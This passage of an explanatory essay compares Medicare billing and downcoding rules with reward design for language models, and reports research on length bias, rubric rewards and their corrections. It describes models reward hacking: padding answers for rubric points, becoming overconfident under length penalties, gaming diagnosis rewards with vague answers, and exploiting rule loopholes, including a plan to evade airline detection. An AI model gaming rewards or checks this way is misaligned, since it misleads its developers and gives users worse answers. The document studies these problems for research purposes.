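An automatic reduction costs the insurer little and doesn't require proof that a particular doctor upcoded, but it also lowers payments to doctors who coded correctly. At Medicare's 2026 fees, a drop from level 4 to level 3 costs the doctor $40, and a drop from level 5 to level 4 costs $57, or about 30% in both cases. Cigna pays its own rates, but the proportions are probably similar.

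The harm this does depends on how accurately the insurer chooses which claims to reduce. If it reduces 100 claims from level 4 to level 3 and 20 of them belong at level 3, it recovers $800 that it should not have paid and withholds $3,200 that it owes. By this measure, the reductions do more good than harm only if more than half of the claims were billed too high. Doctors can send in their records to get the money back, but many won't, because at the $3 a minute assumed earlier, a fourteen-minute appeal costs more than the $40 at stake.

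Doctors with the fullest notes are the most likely to win an appeal, so a policy aimed at the effects of AI scribes gives doctors another reason to buy one. A doctor who writes four accurate lines about a difficult case is at a disadvantage, as under the old rules. Dai and his co-authors expect the same pattern across the market, with early adopters gaining for a while before insurers lower what they pay everyone. Small practices and clinics for poorer patients, which tend to adopt late, would then face the lower rates without having had the gains.

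Dai and his co-authors recommend that regulators make insurers' downcoding criteria public and open to appeal, and that audits target unjustified claims instead of long notes. Public criteria would be fairer to doctors, who may now have to guess why a claim was cut, but every scribe vendor would also learn what a level 4 note has to contain.

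## Experiments on length rewards in AI training

The national studies of the 2021 billing reform had no control group, but AI developers can train copies of one language model under different rewards and compare the answers. Researchers often study length this way. Proxy gaming by an AI model in training is usually called reward hacking. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls the exploitation of writing style, "especially response length", its most common form.

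### From human comparisons to a trained model

Training from human feedback starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. The model produces two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these choices.

They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices. It gives each answer a score R, and the standard formula turns two scores into a probability:

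> P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

In the last step, the language model answers new questions, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often subtract a term for how far the model has drifted from its starting point, since a model that drifts too far may end up with strange text that happens to score well:

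> quantity to maximize = R(answer) − β × drift

Length can influence every step. People may choose a longer answer because it contains more useful information, or only because it looks thorough. The reward model learns from their choices without seeing their reasons, and length is an easy feature to pick up. If it scores longer answers higher at equal quality, it has a length bias. The last step then reinforces whatever raises the score, and adding a paragraph is usually easier than getting a hard question right. Developers may not notice, because the judges that evaluate the finished model can have the same bias.

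### A reward for length alone

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the increase in reward from this kind of training came from longer answers. They trained a language model with seven billion parameters, small for the time, on three sets of preferences. To separate the effect of length from other changes, they grouped answers by length and measured how much the reward had risen within each group.

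| | WebGPT (general questions) | Stack (technical questions) | RLCD (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of preferences | Human raters | Website upvotes | Generated by a model |
| Average answer before training | 100 tokens | 203 tokens | 59 tokens |
| Average answer after training | 230 tokens | 257 tokens | 94 tokens |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against the untrained model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
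| Win rate against the untrained model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The 2% for WebGPT is shaky because answers grew so much that few had a counterpart of similar length from before training. With a stronger drift term, which held answers to 120 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), the share was 15%, so most of the gain still came from length.

For the last row of the table, the researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored content:

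> R = 1 − |length / target − 1|

With a target of 156 tokens, an answer of 156 tokens scores 1 and one of 78 tokens scores 0.5. Training on this formula reproduced nearly all of the measured improvement.

That result casts doubt on the measurement as well as the reward models, because the judges were AI models that may have favored length. But length can't fully explain it. On WebGPT, the model trained on the formula averaged only 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons. When the researchers instead took the longest of eight answers from the untrained model, those answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. Singhal and his co-authors suggest that the drift term discouraged repetitive filler, so the model had to reach the target length with more descriptive text.

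"A Long Way to Go" traced the problem mainly to the reward models. People in the WebGPT data preferred longer answers only slightly, yet the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Balancing the data by length removed the correlation, but the reward model had apparently learned little else, because it then predicted people's choices only 52.6% of the time, down from 61.5% and barely better than chance.

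### Do current reward models still favor length?

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models. Four were near the top of a public leaderboard, and the fifth was an older one based on the DeBERTa model. The researchers used grade-school math problems because a correct solution can get longer without becoming wrong. Each problem had a correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a wordy version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct answer is the original or the wordy version.

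All five models failed this test, but in different directions. The older model did no better than chance when the answers were of normal length, but it usually preferred the correct answer when that answer was wordy. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias and were more likely to choose a wrong answer when the correct one was wordy. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

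Marking the wordy version down somewhat is reasonable, since a math solution with nearly three times as many words is worse to read, but ranking it below a wrong answer is harder to defend. The test covers only problems with a definite answer, so it doesn't show how length affects these models' rankings of open-ended advice.

### Taking length out of the score

The simplest correction is a penalty that the developer chooses:

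> R′ = R − λ × length

If λ is too small, answers keep growing, but if it is too large, the model may learn only to shorten them. When Singhal's team tried a related penalty, training failed to raise the reward at all on two of their three datasets. On the third, answers shrank from 94 to 72 tokens but won only 44% of comparisons with answers from ordinary training.

A second method estimates the correction from data. The developer takes a sample of scored answers, fits a line that predicts the score from length, and subtracts the predicted part:

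> R′ = R − g × length, where g is the slope of the line

Some versions fit a curve instead.

The third method, projection, changes the reward model's internal calculation. Before it produces a score, the reward model represents an answer as a long list of numbers, h. Researchers average this list over wordy answers and over concise ones, and take the difference as the direction p that represents length (scaled so that p has length 1). They then remove that direction:

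> h′ = h − (p · h) p

If the list had only two numbers and p pointed along the first, (3, 4) would become (0, 4). The reward model computes its score from what is left.

An invented example shows how a length penalty, here 1 point per 100 tokens, can help with one question and do harm with another. A user asks whether loratadine is suitable for hay fever, and the longer answer adds only general facts about pollen. A parent asks what to do about a child's fever, and the longer answer adds the warning signs that call for urgent care. The line fitted to the answers' scores rises 0.65 points per 100 tokens, because the two long answers average 2.65 points and the two short ones 2.00.

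| Answer | Tokens | Reward | After the penalty | After regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hay fever, short | 100 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.35 |
| Hay fever, with pollen facts | 200 | 2.6 | 0.60 | 1.30 |
| Child's fever, short | 100 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.35 |
| Child's fever, with warning signs | 200 | 2.7 | 0.70 | 1.40 |

Without a correction, the longer answer wins in both cases. The penalty fixes the first case, but in the second it makes the answer without the warning signs win. Regression gets both cases right, but only because the reward model already scored the warning signs slightly higher than the pollen facts. If most long answers in the sample had contained needed content, the slope would have been steeper and regression would also have favored the answer without the warning signs.

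Fein and colleagues used projection, and it worked fairly well on the older model. On a broad benchmark, the correlation between that model's scores and answer length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. For one of the newer models that had overcorrected, the correlation rose slightly, as intended, from 0.27 to 0.31. Average accuracy on the benchmark across the five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

They also had each reward model pick the best of 64 answers to the same question, which is closer to actual use. On math problems, the correction reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.076 to 0.007 and raised the share of correct picks from 62.1% to 62.8%. Removing the length signal therefore had little effect on the models' accuracy. The researchers did not train a language model on the corrected scores.

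### When a correction shifts the bias

An overlapping team did train a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, in *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026). They rewarded it with the score from a leading reward model, minus 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, and repeated the training four times at each setting.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
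| Confidence the model expresses (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that it expresses more confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on trivia questions with free answers | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice exam did not change, and there was no measurable change in the model's tendency to give in to users who disagreed with it. Training without the length penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage to both. Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution, meaning that the model learns a new shortcut when a correction removes the old one. Hedging adds words and reward models tend to score hedged answers lower, so an overconfident answer both reduces the length penalty and tends to earn a higher score.

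The penalty made the model more confident and less accurate, but the experiment does not show that overconfidence caused the drop in accuracy. Accuracy may also have fallen because shorter answers left out useful working. The reward model was the one whose length correlation had risen slightly under projection, and Fein's team counts it among those that overcorrect. The experiment is therefore better evidence about penalizing length without first checking for a bias than about correcting a real preference for long answers.

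A simplified model in the paper explains why such failures are hard to predict. Suppose that answers vary in length, confidence and true quality, that these follow a normal distribution, and that the reward adds up all three. Removing length from the reward then changes the trained model's averages by

> change in quality = −cov(length, quality) / β
>
> change in confidence = −cov(length, confidence) / β

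The covariances measure how the features vary together in the answers the language model wrote before this training. If its longer answers tend to be better, removing the reward for length lowers quality. If its longer answers hedge more, the second covariance is negative and confidence rises. A smaller β lets the model drift further, which makes both effects larger.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same correction to the same reward model, with identical benchmark results, can succeed with one language model and do harm with another. Benchmark results alone therefore can't show whether a correction will work, so developers have to check the trained language model's answers for length and other biases.

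Few published works on correcting reward biases both measure whether the corrected reward improves answers and check thoroughly for new biases. Of the 30 that the team surveyed, 12 reported better answers but did not check thoroughly for new biases, and 13 did not measure whether answers improved. In the other five, true quality fell in at least one setting. One of the five is the team's own projection method, which still improved results on four of five reward models.

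The team also retested a published length correction that fits a curve. Across a whole set of questions, it cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But training compares answers to the same question, and in those comparisons all four newer reward models scored shorter answers higher after the correction. Three of the four had a stronger length bias than before. On math problems, the same correction made all five models score longer answers higher.

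### Rewards that count items

Many developers now replace the single score with a rubric, a list of criteria for each question. HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI, works this way. As *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains, each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, and the score is

> points for the criteria met / total of all positive points

with a minimum of 0. An answer that meets criteria worth 7 and 5 points and makes an error worth −4, on a rubric with 20 positive points, scores 8/20, or 40%.

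Rubric rewards are the AI rewards closest to the counted elements of the 1997 guidelines, because each item earns its points once a checker finds it in the text. A rubric's criteria do have the advantage of suiting the particular question, and they can subtract points for errors, though in most rubrics few of them do. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) classified about 13,000 criteria and found that 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something. Only 9% depended on avoiding something or on whether a statement was true.

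Researchers trained a language model with seven billion parameters on medical and science questions, using an AI model to check the answers against a set of criteria. With a weak checker, the medical model increasingly earned points it didn't deserve. By the end of training, three stronger AI judges unanimously rejected 65% of the newly credited criteria, up from 39%. Often the answer had met only part of the criterion.

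A stronger checker kept that figure between 15% and 21% but did not solve the problem. AI judges preferred the trained medical model's answer on 86% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.1 points, while conciseness fell by 2.9 and factual correctness by 0.9. Answers became much longer and contained more false claims. This fits with the model having learned to add content, but the study did not vary the rubric, so it could not show that the rubric's emphasis on content was the cause.

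*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a more direct test. The researchers first edited a model's answers to 300 medical questions and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing the answer changed it.

Training Qwen3-4B, a small model, on the sum of the rubric points its answers earned raised its score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria, which test whether the answer gets the main decision right for that patient, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers became four times as long. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

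One of those two criteria is that the referral to a doctor not be buried in text, so this measure partly penalizes long answers by design. The untrained model also scored well partly by giving cautious answers that left out much of what the question called for. But two AI judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, one in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%.

Length itself was not the main problem. Halving the maximum answer length made answers 42% shorter and left the score on the physicians' criteria almost unchanged, at 27.1. Changing how the points combined helped more:

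| Training reward | Question-specific criteria | Physicians' criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of points | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum of points, shorter limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |

In the grouped version, an answer gets a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. Suppose a group has four criteria worth one point each. Under a simple sum, meeting one more criterion always adds a point. With grouping, if the model meets each of the other three half the time, meeting the fourth adds only half a point on average (4 × 0.5³). If it meets each of the others 90% of the time, meeting the fourth adds an average of 2.9 points. The model therefore gains more by completing a nearly complete group than by adding isolated easy items.

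Grouping recovered about a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria. The rest of the loss may remain because the groups' points are added together, so a model can still gain by adding material. With a simple sum, the equivalent quality measure fell by 11 points in science and 7 in dialogue but rose by 16 in creative and other writing, which the researchers could not explain.

*KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a larger medical model, supports the case for one overall score. Its developers trained one version on separately scored criteria and another on a single judgment of the whole rubric. Separate scoring led to answers about twice as long, which met 90% of the positive criteria instead of 73%. The developers suggest that a judge who gives one score stops giving more credit for further items, while a sum of separate scores rises with each item.

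*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a known bias to the AI judge so that researchers can tell when a model starts to exploit it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, so that a fixed template earns reward less reliably. However, if the criteria are weighted equally and their scores are simply added, an extra item still earns as much reward on average as before.

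### Subtracting points for length

Medical benchmarks have begun to adjust their scores for length. HealthBench Professional, a 2026 benchmark based on clinicians' requests, uses

> adjusted score = score − c × (characters − 2,000)

With the benchmark's value of c, every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000 cost 2.9 points out of 100, and a shorter answer gains at the same rate. The KMed developers applied the formula to HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult questions, with a larger c that makes 1,000 characters cost 7.8 points. This changed the order of the models:

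| Model | Unadjusted score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| KMed-31B | 41.9 | 25.3 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 38.6 | 41.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.3 | 32.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B-IT, from which KMed-31B was built | 23.0 | 18.5 |

KMed-31B scored 19 points higher than its base model before the length adjustment and 7 points higher after it, so about a third of the gain remained. Its answers averaged about 4,100 characters, compared with 1,700 for GPT-5.6-sol. On HealthBench Professional, which penalizes length less, nearly three quarters of the gain remained. The apparent benefit of medical training therefore depends heavily on the size of the length penalty, c.

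One way to choose c is to measure how much scores rise with extra length. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, asked two models for concise, normal or detailed answers to the same 406 clinical questions. Scores rose with length in both models, by an average of 5.8 points per 1,000 characters. This figure isn't directly comparable with HealthBench's because the questions and answers were in Chinese, which conveys more per character than English.

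The experiment confirms that models can gain points by writing more, without any further training. But asking for detail also brings out relevant facts, so some of those points are deserved, and subtracting all of them would overcorrect. When the researchers made this adjustment to ten models' scores, however, the ranking stayed the same on questions based on real laboratory reports and changed only slightly on simpler scenarios.

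A length adjustment can also push developers too far towards short answers. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical system tuned to HealthBench Professional. Among its 525 answers, those under 2,000 characters had the lowest average rubric score, 0.47, compared with 0.68 for answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters and 0.71 for those of 4,000 to 5,000. The developers attribute the low scores to missing content that the rubric required, though the short answers may also have been to different kinds of questions. They set a target of 2,000 to 3,000 characters, which cut the average answer from 4,383 to 2,789.

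## What the billing redesigns imply for AI reward design

Medicare paid for elements that a reviewer could count in a note, and AI developers reward features that software can score in an answer. The two arrangements correspond roughly as follows, though some of the matches are poor:

| In billing | In AI training | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Payer | The developer who chooses the reward | Well. Both reward something they can check in place of something they can't. |
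| Clinician | The language model in training | Poorly. A doctor decides how to respond to a fee, while training changes the model itself. |
| Note | The model's answer | Partly. A note is a record of the work, but an answer usually is the work. |
| Counted element | A rubric item, or any other feature that raises the score | Well for rubrics, which developers write down. Poorly for a length bias that a reward model has learned. |
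| Template | Phrasing the model has learned, or standing instructions in its prompt | Poorly. A template is saved text that stays until somebody edits it. |
| Audit | A check on answers by a person or another model | Partly. A developer can check every answer, and can do so before giving the reward. |

Other researchers have compared rules for people with rewards for AI. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) draws lessons from real-world cases of gamed metrics. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) calls regulations "structurally similar to reward functions" because both set measurable thresholds and leave part of the intention unstated.

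*Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the billing case. It treats hospitals' responses to Medicare's diagnosis-based prices as an example of Goodhart's law and introduces a simulated hospital, Medi-Sim, to study such responses. Medi-Sim has billing codes but no clinical notes, so it can't show what happens to note length.

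### Deleting the counted elements

After the 2021 reform, payment no longer depended on documented history and examination, but office notes kept growing. A developer can make a similar change by removing length from the reward and retraining the model.

The result should depend on which model the developer starts from. As Lamparth and colleagues explain, ideal training with a drift term gives each answer a probability proportional to

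> probability under the starting model × e^(R/β)

where R is the reward and β is the strength of the drift term. If two answers earn the same reward, the second factor is the same for both, so their relative probabilities don't change. Suppose that the starting model is three times as likely to give a long answer as a short one of equal quality. After training on a reward that ignores length, it will still be three times as likely.

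A developer who restarts from the model that preceded the length reward therefore gets the old answer lengths back. One who continues from the verbose model keeps the verbose answers, much as doctors kept their templates, unless the new reward favors brevity. The formula describes ideal training, and the published experiments on length did not test this case, though it would be easy to test.

Another option is to keep counting but make false items costly. Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, did this at Oracle Health, which sells record systems. They trained a model to write notes from conversations between doctors and patients. An AI judge lists the facts in the conversation and in the note. Recall is the share of the conversation's facts that the note contains, and precision is the share of the note's facts that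 the conversation supports. The reward is

> 10 × (2 × precision × recall) / (precision + recall)

Suppose a conversation contains 20 facts and the note includes 12 of them, with no errors. The note's reward is 7.5. Adding four invented facts lowers the reward to 6.7, but adding four trivial facts from the conversation raises it to 8.9. This scoring discourages false findings, unlike a count of bullets, but it still rewards padding.

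The padding did not show up in practice. Precision rose from 84% to 90% and recall from 65% to 69%, and another AI judge preferred the trained model's notes for both brevity and completeness. However, training was short, at most three passes through about 800 conversations. Jhaveri and colleagues add that developers could reweight the reward for "billing completeness", which would train a model directly on what payers count.

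### Grading decision making instead

The 2021 rules grade a visit by its decision making, but the doctor still has to describe the decision in the note. KevinMD's opinion article *severe note bloat is fueling dangerous physician burnout* (2026) complains that clinicians now write long notes hoping to reach a higher decision-making level. If so, the incentive to write more has moved to another part of the note.

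Medicare does not check whether a diagnosis was right before it pays, but AI developers can reward a model for reaching a known correct answer. This reward is harder to game than a list of documented elements, but models can still game it. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that earned points for correct diagnoses and began adding rare diseases to every case and giving diagnoses vague enough to match many diseases. For the patient with the runny nose, "inflammation of the nose" would cover both allergic rhinitis and a common cold.

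The researchers added a penalty for both habits. It applies when a diagnosis contradicts the facts of the case, such as one that is impossible for the patient's sex, or matches most of the similar but wrong diagnoses listed with the original case, which means it is too vague to be useful.

According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, checking only the final answer encourages models to guess and then make up the reasoning, because a sound argument and an invented one earn the same score. Medicare has the opposite problem because it grades the written reasoning without checking whether the conclusion was right.

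The experiments with medical rubrics suggest that developers should grade the decision as a whole, because one overall score did less damage than separate points for each item. By that standard, the data measure is the weakest part of the current billing rules because it still counts tests one by one.

### Paying for time

Doctors can now choose to bill by the minutes they spend on a patient. The equivalent for a language model would be a reward for the number of tokens it generates while working on a problem. A developer can count tokens far more reliably than an auditor can check a doctor's minutes.

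The number of tokens a model generates is a poor measure of its progress. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, gave a small model 64 unrelated multiplication problems in one prompt and let it generate up to 49,152 tokens. It got fewer than 5% of the last few problems right, even though they were no harder than the first. Its earlier working seems to have gotten in the way. When software regularly replaced that working with a short summary, the share of correct answers across all 64 problems rose from 47% to 82%. On harder mathematics, some runs that kept going ended in loops of repeated text.

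Cao and Xie did not reward the model for using more tokens, so their results don't show how it would respond to such a reward. It would probably lead to worse padding than billing incentives do in doctors' notes, because doctors have limited time, while a model can repeat itself for as long as the developer pays for the computing.

### One flat rate

The $93 fee that CMS proposed in 2018 would have removed most of the reward for padding, along with the extra pay for difficult visits. Doctors would still have treated their patients, because they have other reasons to do so.

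An AI model in training learns nothing from a flat reward. In a common training method, which Liu and colleagues also use, the model gives several answers to the same question, and the software subtracts the group's average reward from each:

> training signal = reward − average reward for the group

If every answer gets the same reward, the training signal is zero, so a developer who adopts a flat rate has in effect stopped training. That may sometimes be sensible, but it won't improve the model.

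The same formula also adjusts for difficulty. Suppose two answers to an easy question score 9 and 8, and two answers to a hard one score 3 and 2. After subtracting each pair's average, the better answer in each pair gets +0.5 and the worse one −0.5, so the model isn't penalized for being given the hard question. Medicare can't make this adjustment because it can't send the same patient to several doctors and compare their notes.

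Developers also correct for difficulty within the reward. In *MaxIM*, Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) trained a model to keep a running summary for another model to use. They score a summary by how easily the right answer can be predicted from it, then subtract the score for the same question with no summary. Otherwise, even an uninformative summary would score well on an easy question.

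The main objection to the flat fee was that it would have underpaid doctors with complicated patients. This objection matters little in AI training as long as the developer chooses the questions. It could matter more if a model can choose its own tasks, since a model that received the same reward for each would do best to pick easy ones.

### Changing the templates

Geisinger's emergency notes shrank by at least a third after it replaced its clinicians' templates. The nearest equivalent for a language model is changing its standing instructions.

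Cao and Xie tried this with the model that wrote their summaries. They asked for 150 words instead of 250 and doubled the maximum length so that fewer summaries would be cut off. The median length barely changed, from 502 tokens to 513, and the model that used the summaries solved no more problems. The original limit had cut off 62% of the summaries, so the 502-token median understates how long they would otherwise have been, and the new instruction may have had some effect. The summarizer was also small, and larger models usually follow instructions better.

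Geisinger's lesson about defaults doesn't transfer well to language models. Its old text stayed because removing it took work, but a language model writes each answer from scratch, and a developer can change its instructions for every user at once. The lesson applies better to AI scribes, since a vendor's default format can determine what goes into thousands of doctors' notes.

### Auditing and downcoding afterwards

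A payer can also keep the rule unchanged and penalize abuse. Liu and colleagues built 72 simulated rule systems to test this approach, 32 of them based on real regulations with loopholes that lawmakers, regulators or companies later closed. They removed the corrections and trained a model to earn as many points as possible. Nobody told it to look for loopholes, but it rediscovered 61% of the known ones.

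Multiplying the penalties by as much as 20 delayed the first loophole but did little to reduce the number the model eventually found. One of its plans for cheap air travel shows why. The plan told travelers to book a longer trip and skip the last flight, which airlines forbid, and to bring only carry-on luggage and keep their frequent-flyer accounts off such bookings, which would make the trick harder to detect. Padding in a note can also be hard to detect, because an auditor who reads only the note may find nothing wrong. Another AI model scored the plans, so the study is better evidence about what training rewards than about what would work on a real airline.

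Audits can also reduce one problem while worsening another. In the Medi-Sim simulation, they reduced upcoding but more than doubled the rate at which providers favored simpler cases. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules for how providers respond and did not calibrate them to real hospitals, so the size of the effect means little. They also found a set of incentives that eliminated upcoding and halved the share of patients turned away, while the hospital kept about three quarters of the funds it had under a purely profit-driven policy. In the simulation, changing the incentives therefore worked better than auditing alone.

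Experiments with length penalties in AI training are stronger evidence of the same kind of shift, because researchers measured it in a trained model. A length penalty also resembles automatic downcoding, since it lowers the scores of long answers whether or not they need the length.

Developers have a clear advantage over payers because they can check an answer before rewarding it. But the checker should not be the model that wrote the answer. When Liu and colleagues had their model review its own loopholes, it flagged only 37% of them as exploitative.

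### Paying for what the next reader can do

Payers have barely tried scoring a note by how well its next reader can use it. KevinMD's *ai medical notes are losing the patient story* (2026), another opinion article, makes a similar proposal, that payers should judge notes mainly on their clinical value.

One way to do it would be to give the note to a second clinician and ask them questions a colleague would need answered. For the runny nose, these might be which drug the patient is taking and when the patient should come back. Both versions of that note contain the answers, but the clinician would find them faster in the short one. Brown and colleagues' mock handoffs were a small test like this.

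Several AI projects already use such a reward. Cao and Xie trained their summarizer by comparing how a second model continued its reasoning after reading the summary with how it continued after reading everything. They also penalized summaries that reached the maximum length. On competition mathematics, the second model solved 59.3% of the problems with these summaries and 55.3% with summaries from the untrained summarizer. Training on the length penalty alone produced summaries with a median length of 139 tokens instead of 419, and the second model solved only 48.1% of the problems with them. A reward based on use can thus lead to a better length than a penalty that ignores content.

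In Jeong and colleagues' experiment, a model read scientific papers in pieces and updated a 500-token summary after each one. A second model then answered questions from the final summary alone, losing points for wrong guesses. It scored 66.4% when the summarizer had been trained and 31.3% when the summarizer had only received instructions.

*RASPER* (Hadizadeh Moghaddam, Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to hospital discharge notes. It rewarded summaries that helped another model predict readmission or recommend medication, and that model did both better with these summaries than with the alternatives tested. The paper also warns that shortening a note does not ensure that it keeps what is useful. The summaries were judged by the model's performance, so the results don't show that a doctor would prefer them.

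These rewards have weaknesses of their own, and some of them look familiar from clinical notes:

- **Copying.** The simplest version of Cao and Xie's reward favored copying the last stretch of text word for word, because that was the best guide to what came next. They had to give more weight to information that the copied text lacked.
- **Invention.** A summary can help its reader by guessing the answer. When Jeong and colleagues left out a term that tied each summary to its source, the score on scientific papers fell to 51.5%. In a separate test on conversations, the share of claims that contradicted the source rose from 4.3% to 6.5%.
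- **Narrowness.** *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that summaries of users' activity narrowed to a few decisive details when the reward was a second model's confidence in its prediction. A clinical note written for one expected question might drop a detail such as recent travel, which mattered for the infant with tuberculous meningitis.

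The choice of test matters too. In the conversation experiment, Jeong and colleagues trained one version only on how accurately its final summary described the user. That version scored almost as well on this test as their full method, but an assistant using its summaries during the conversation satisfied users slightly less than an assistant with no summary.

Some developers also penalize length. *SUMONE* (2026) rewards a summary for enabling another model to reconstruct hidden passages and subtracts a penalty proportional to the summary's length. *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025) penalizes length and rewards accurate predictions made from the summary. In *RLHS* (2025), which deals with advice rather than summaries, the evaluator sees a simulated outcome, such as whether a purchase met the buyer's needs, before rating the answer.

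A payer could not simply base a fee on how easily a second clinician can use a note, because that measures the quality of the note rather than the work of the visit. Easy cases are also easier to hand over, whatever the quality of the note. Every test would take a second clinician's time. An AI reader would be cheaper, but doctors and scribe vendors would soon learn what raises its scores. The test might work better for choosing templates, where a few hundred tests could improve every later note.

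### Where the analogy fails

Many doctors' professional norms would stop them from recording an examination they had not done, even if it paid $35 and nobody would find out. A training algorithm reinforces whatever scores well, without any such restraint, so the billing case may understate how much an AI model would exploit a flawed reward.

Doctors have reasons to document besides billing, and the 2021 reform left those in place, so the length of their notes is weak evidence about what happens when a reward disappears. Several judges may evaluate a model's answers too, but the developer decides which of them affect training.

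A model can also change much faster than a doctor's habits. Cao and Xie trained one of their summarizers in 80 steps, which took five to six hours on three processors. A developer who dislikes the result can restore an earlier copy of the model, but a doctor's habits can't be reset that way.

Developers can also run controlled experiments. Lamparth and colleagues did so with the length penalty, and they recommend testing a correction on at least two starting models and checking confidence and flattery as well as length.

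Length bias in a reward model is harder to remove than the billing counts were. CMS could delete the counts by changing its written rules, but a reward model's bias is learned, so a developer has no rule to delete, and attempts to subtract the bias can backfire. The billing history therefore applies more directly to rubrics, where a developer writes down what earns credit.

### Which lessons carry over

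On several points, a developer can learn more from AI experiments than from Medicare billing. Researchers have shown directly that rewarding separate items can make answers longer and worse, and that penalizing length can harm other qualities of the answers. The billing evidence suggests the same but can't isolate the cause.

The lessons about defaults and audits are only suggestive, because Geisinger changed its templates and its billing rules at the same time, and the best evidence on heavier penalties comes from simulations.

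Removing a reward does not undo its effects, and of the lessons from the billing redesigns, this one holds up best. Old templates are the most likely reason clinical notes stayed long, and the drift term in AI training could similarly keep answers long. Going back to an earlier model solves only part of the problem, because verbose answers may also have entered the data that developers use to train later models and reward models. Nobody has measured how much length bias persists through this data, but a developer who changes a reward should also check the data collected under the old one.

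The billing case also suggests that a reward can get worse without anyone changing it, as the counting rules probably did once templates made normal findings quick to insert. A developer who reuses an old rubric for a new model should check whether the items on it have become easier to produce without doing the work.
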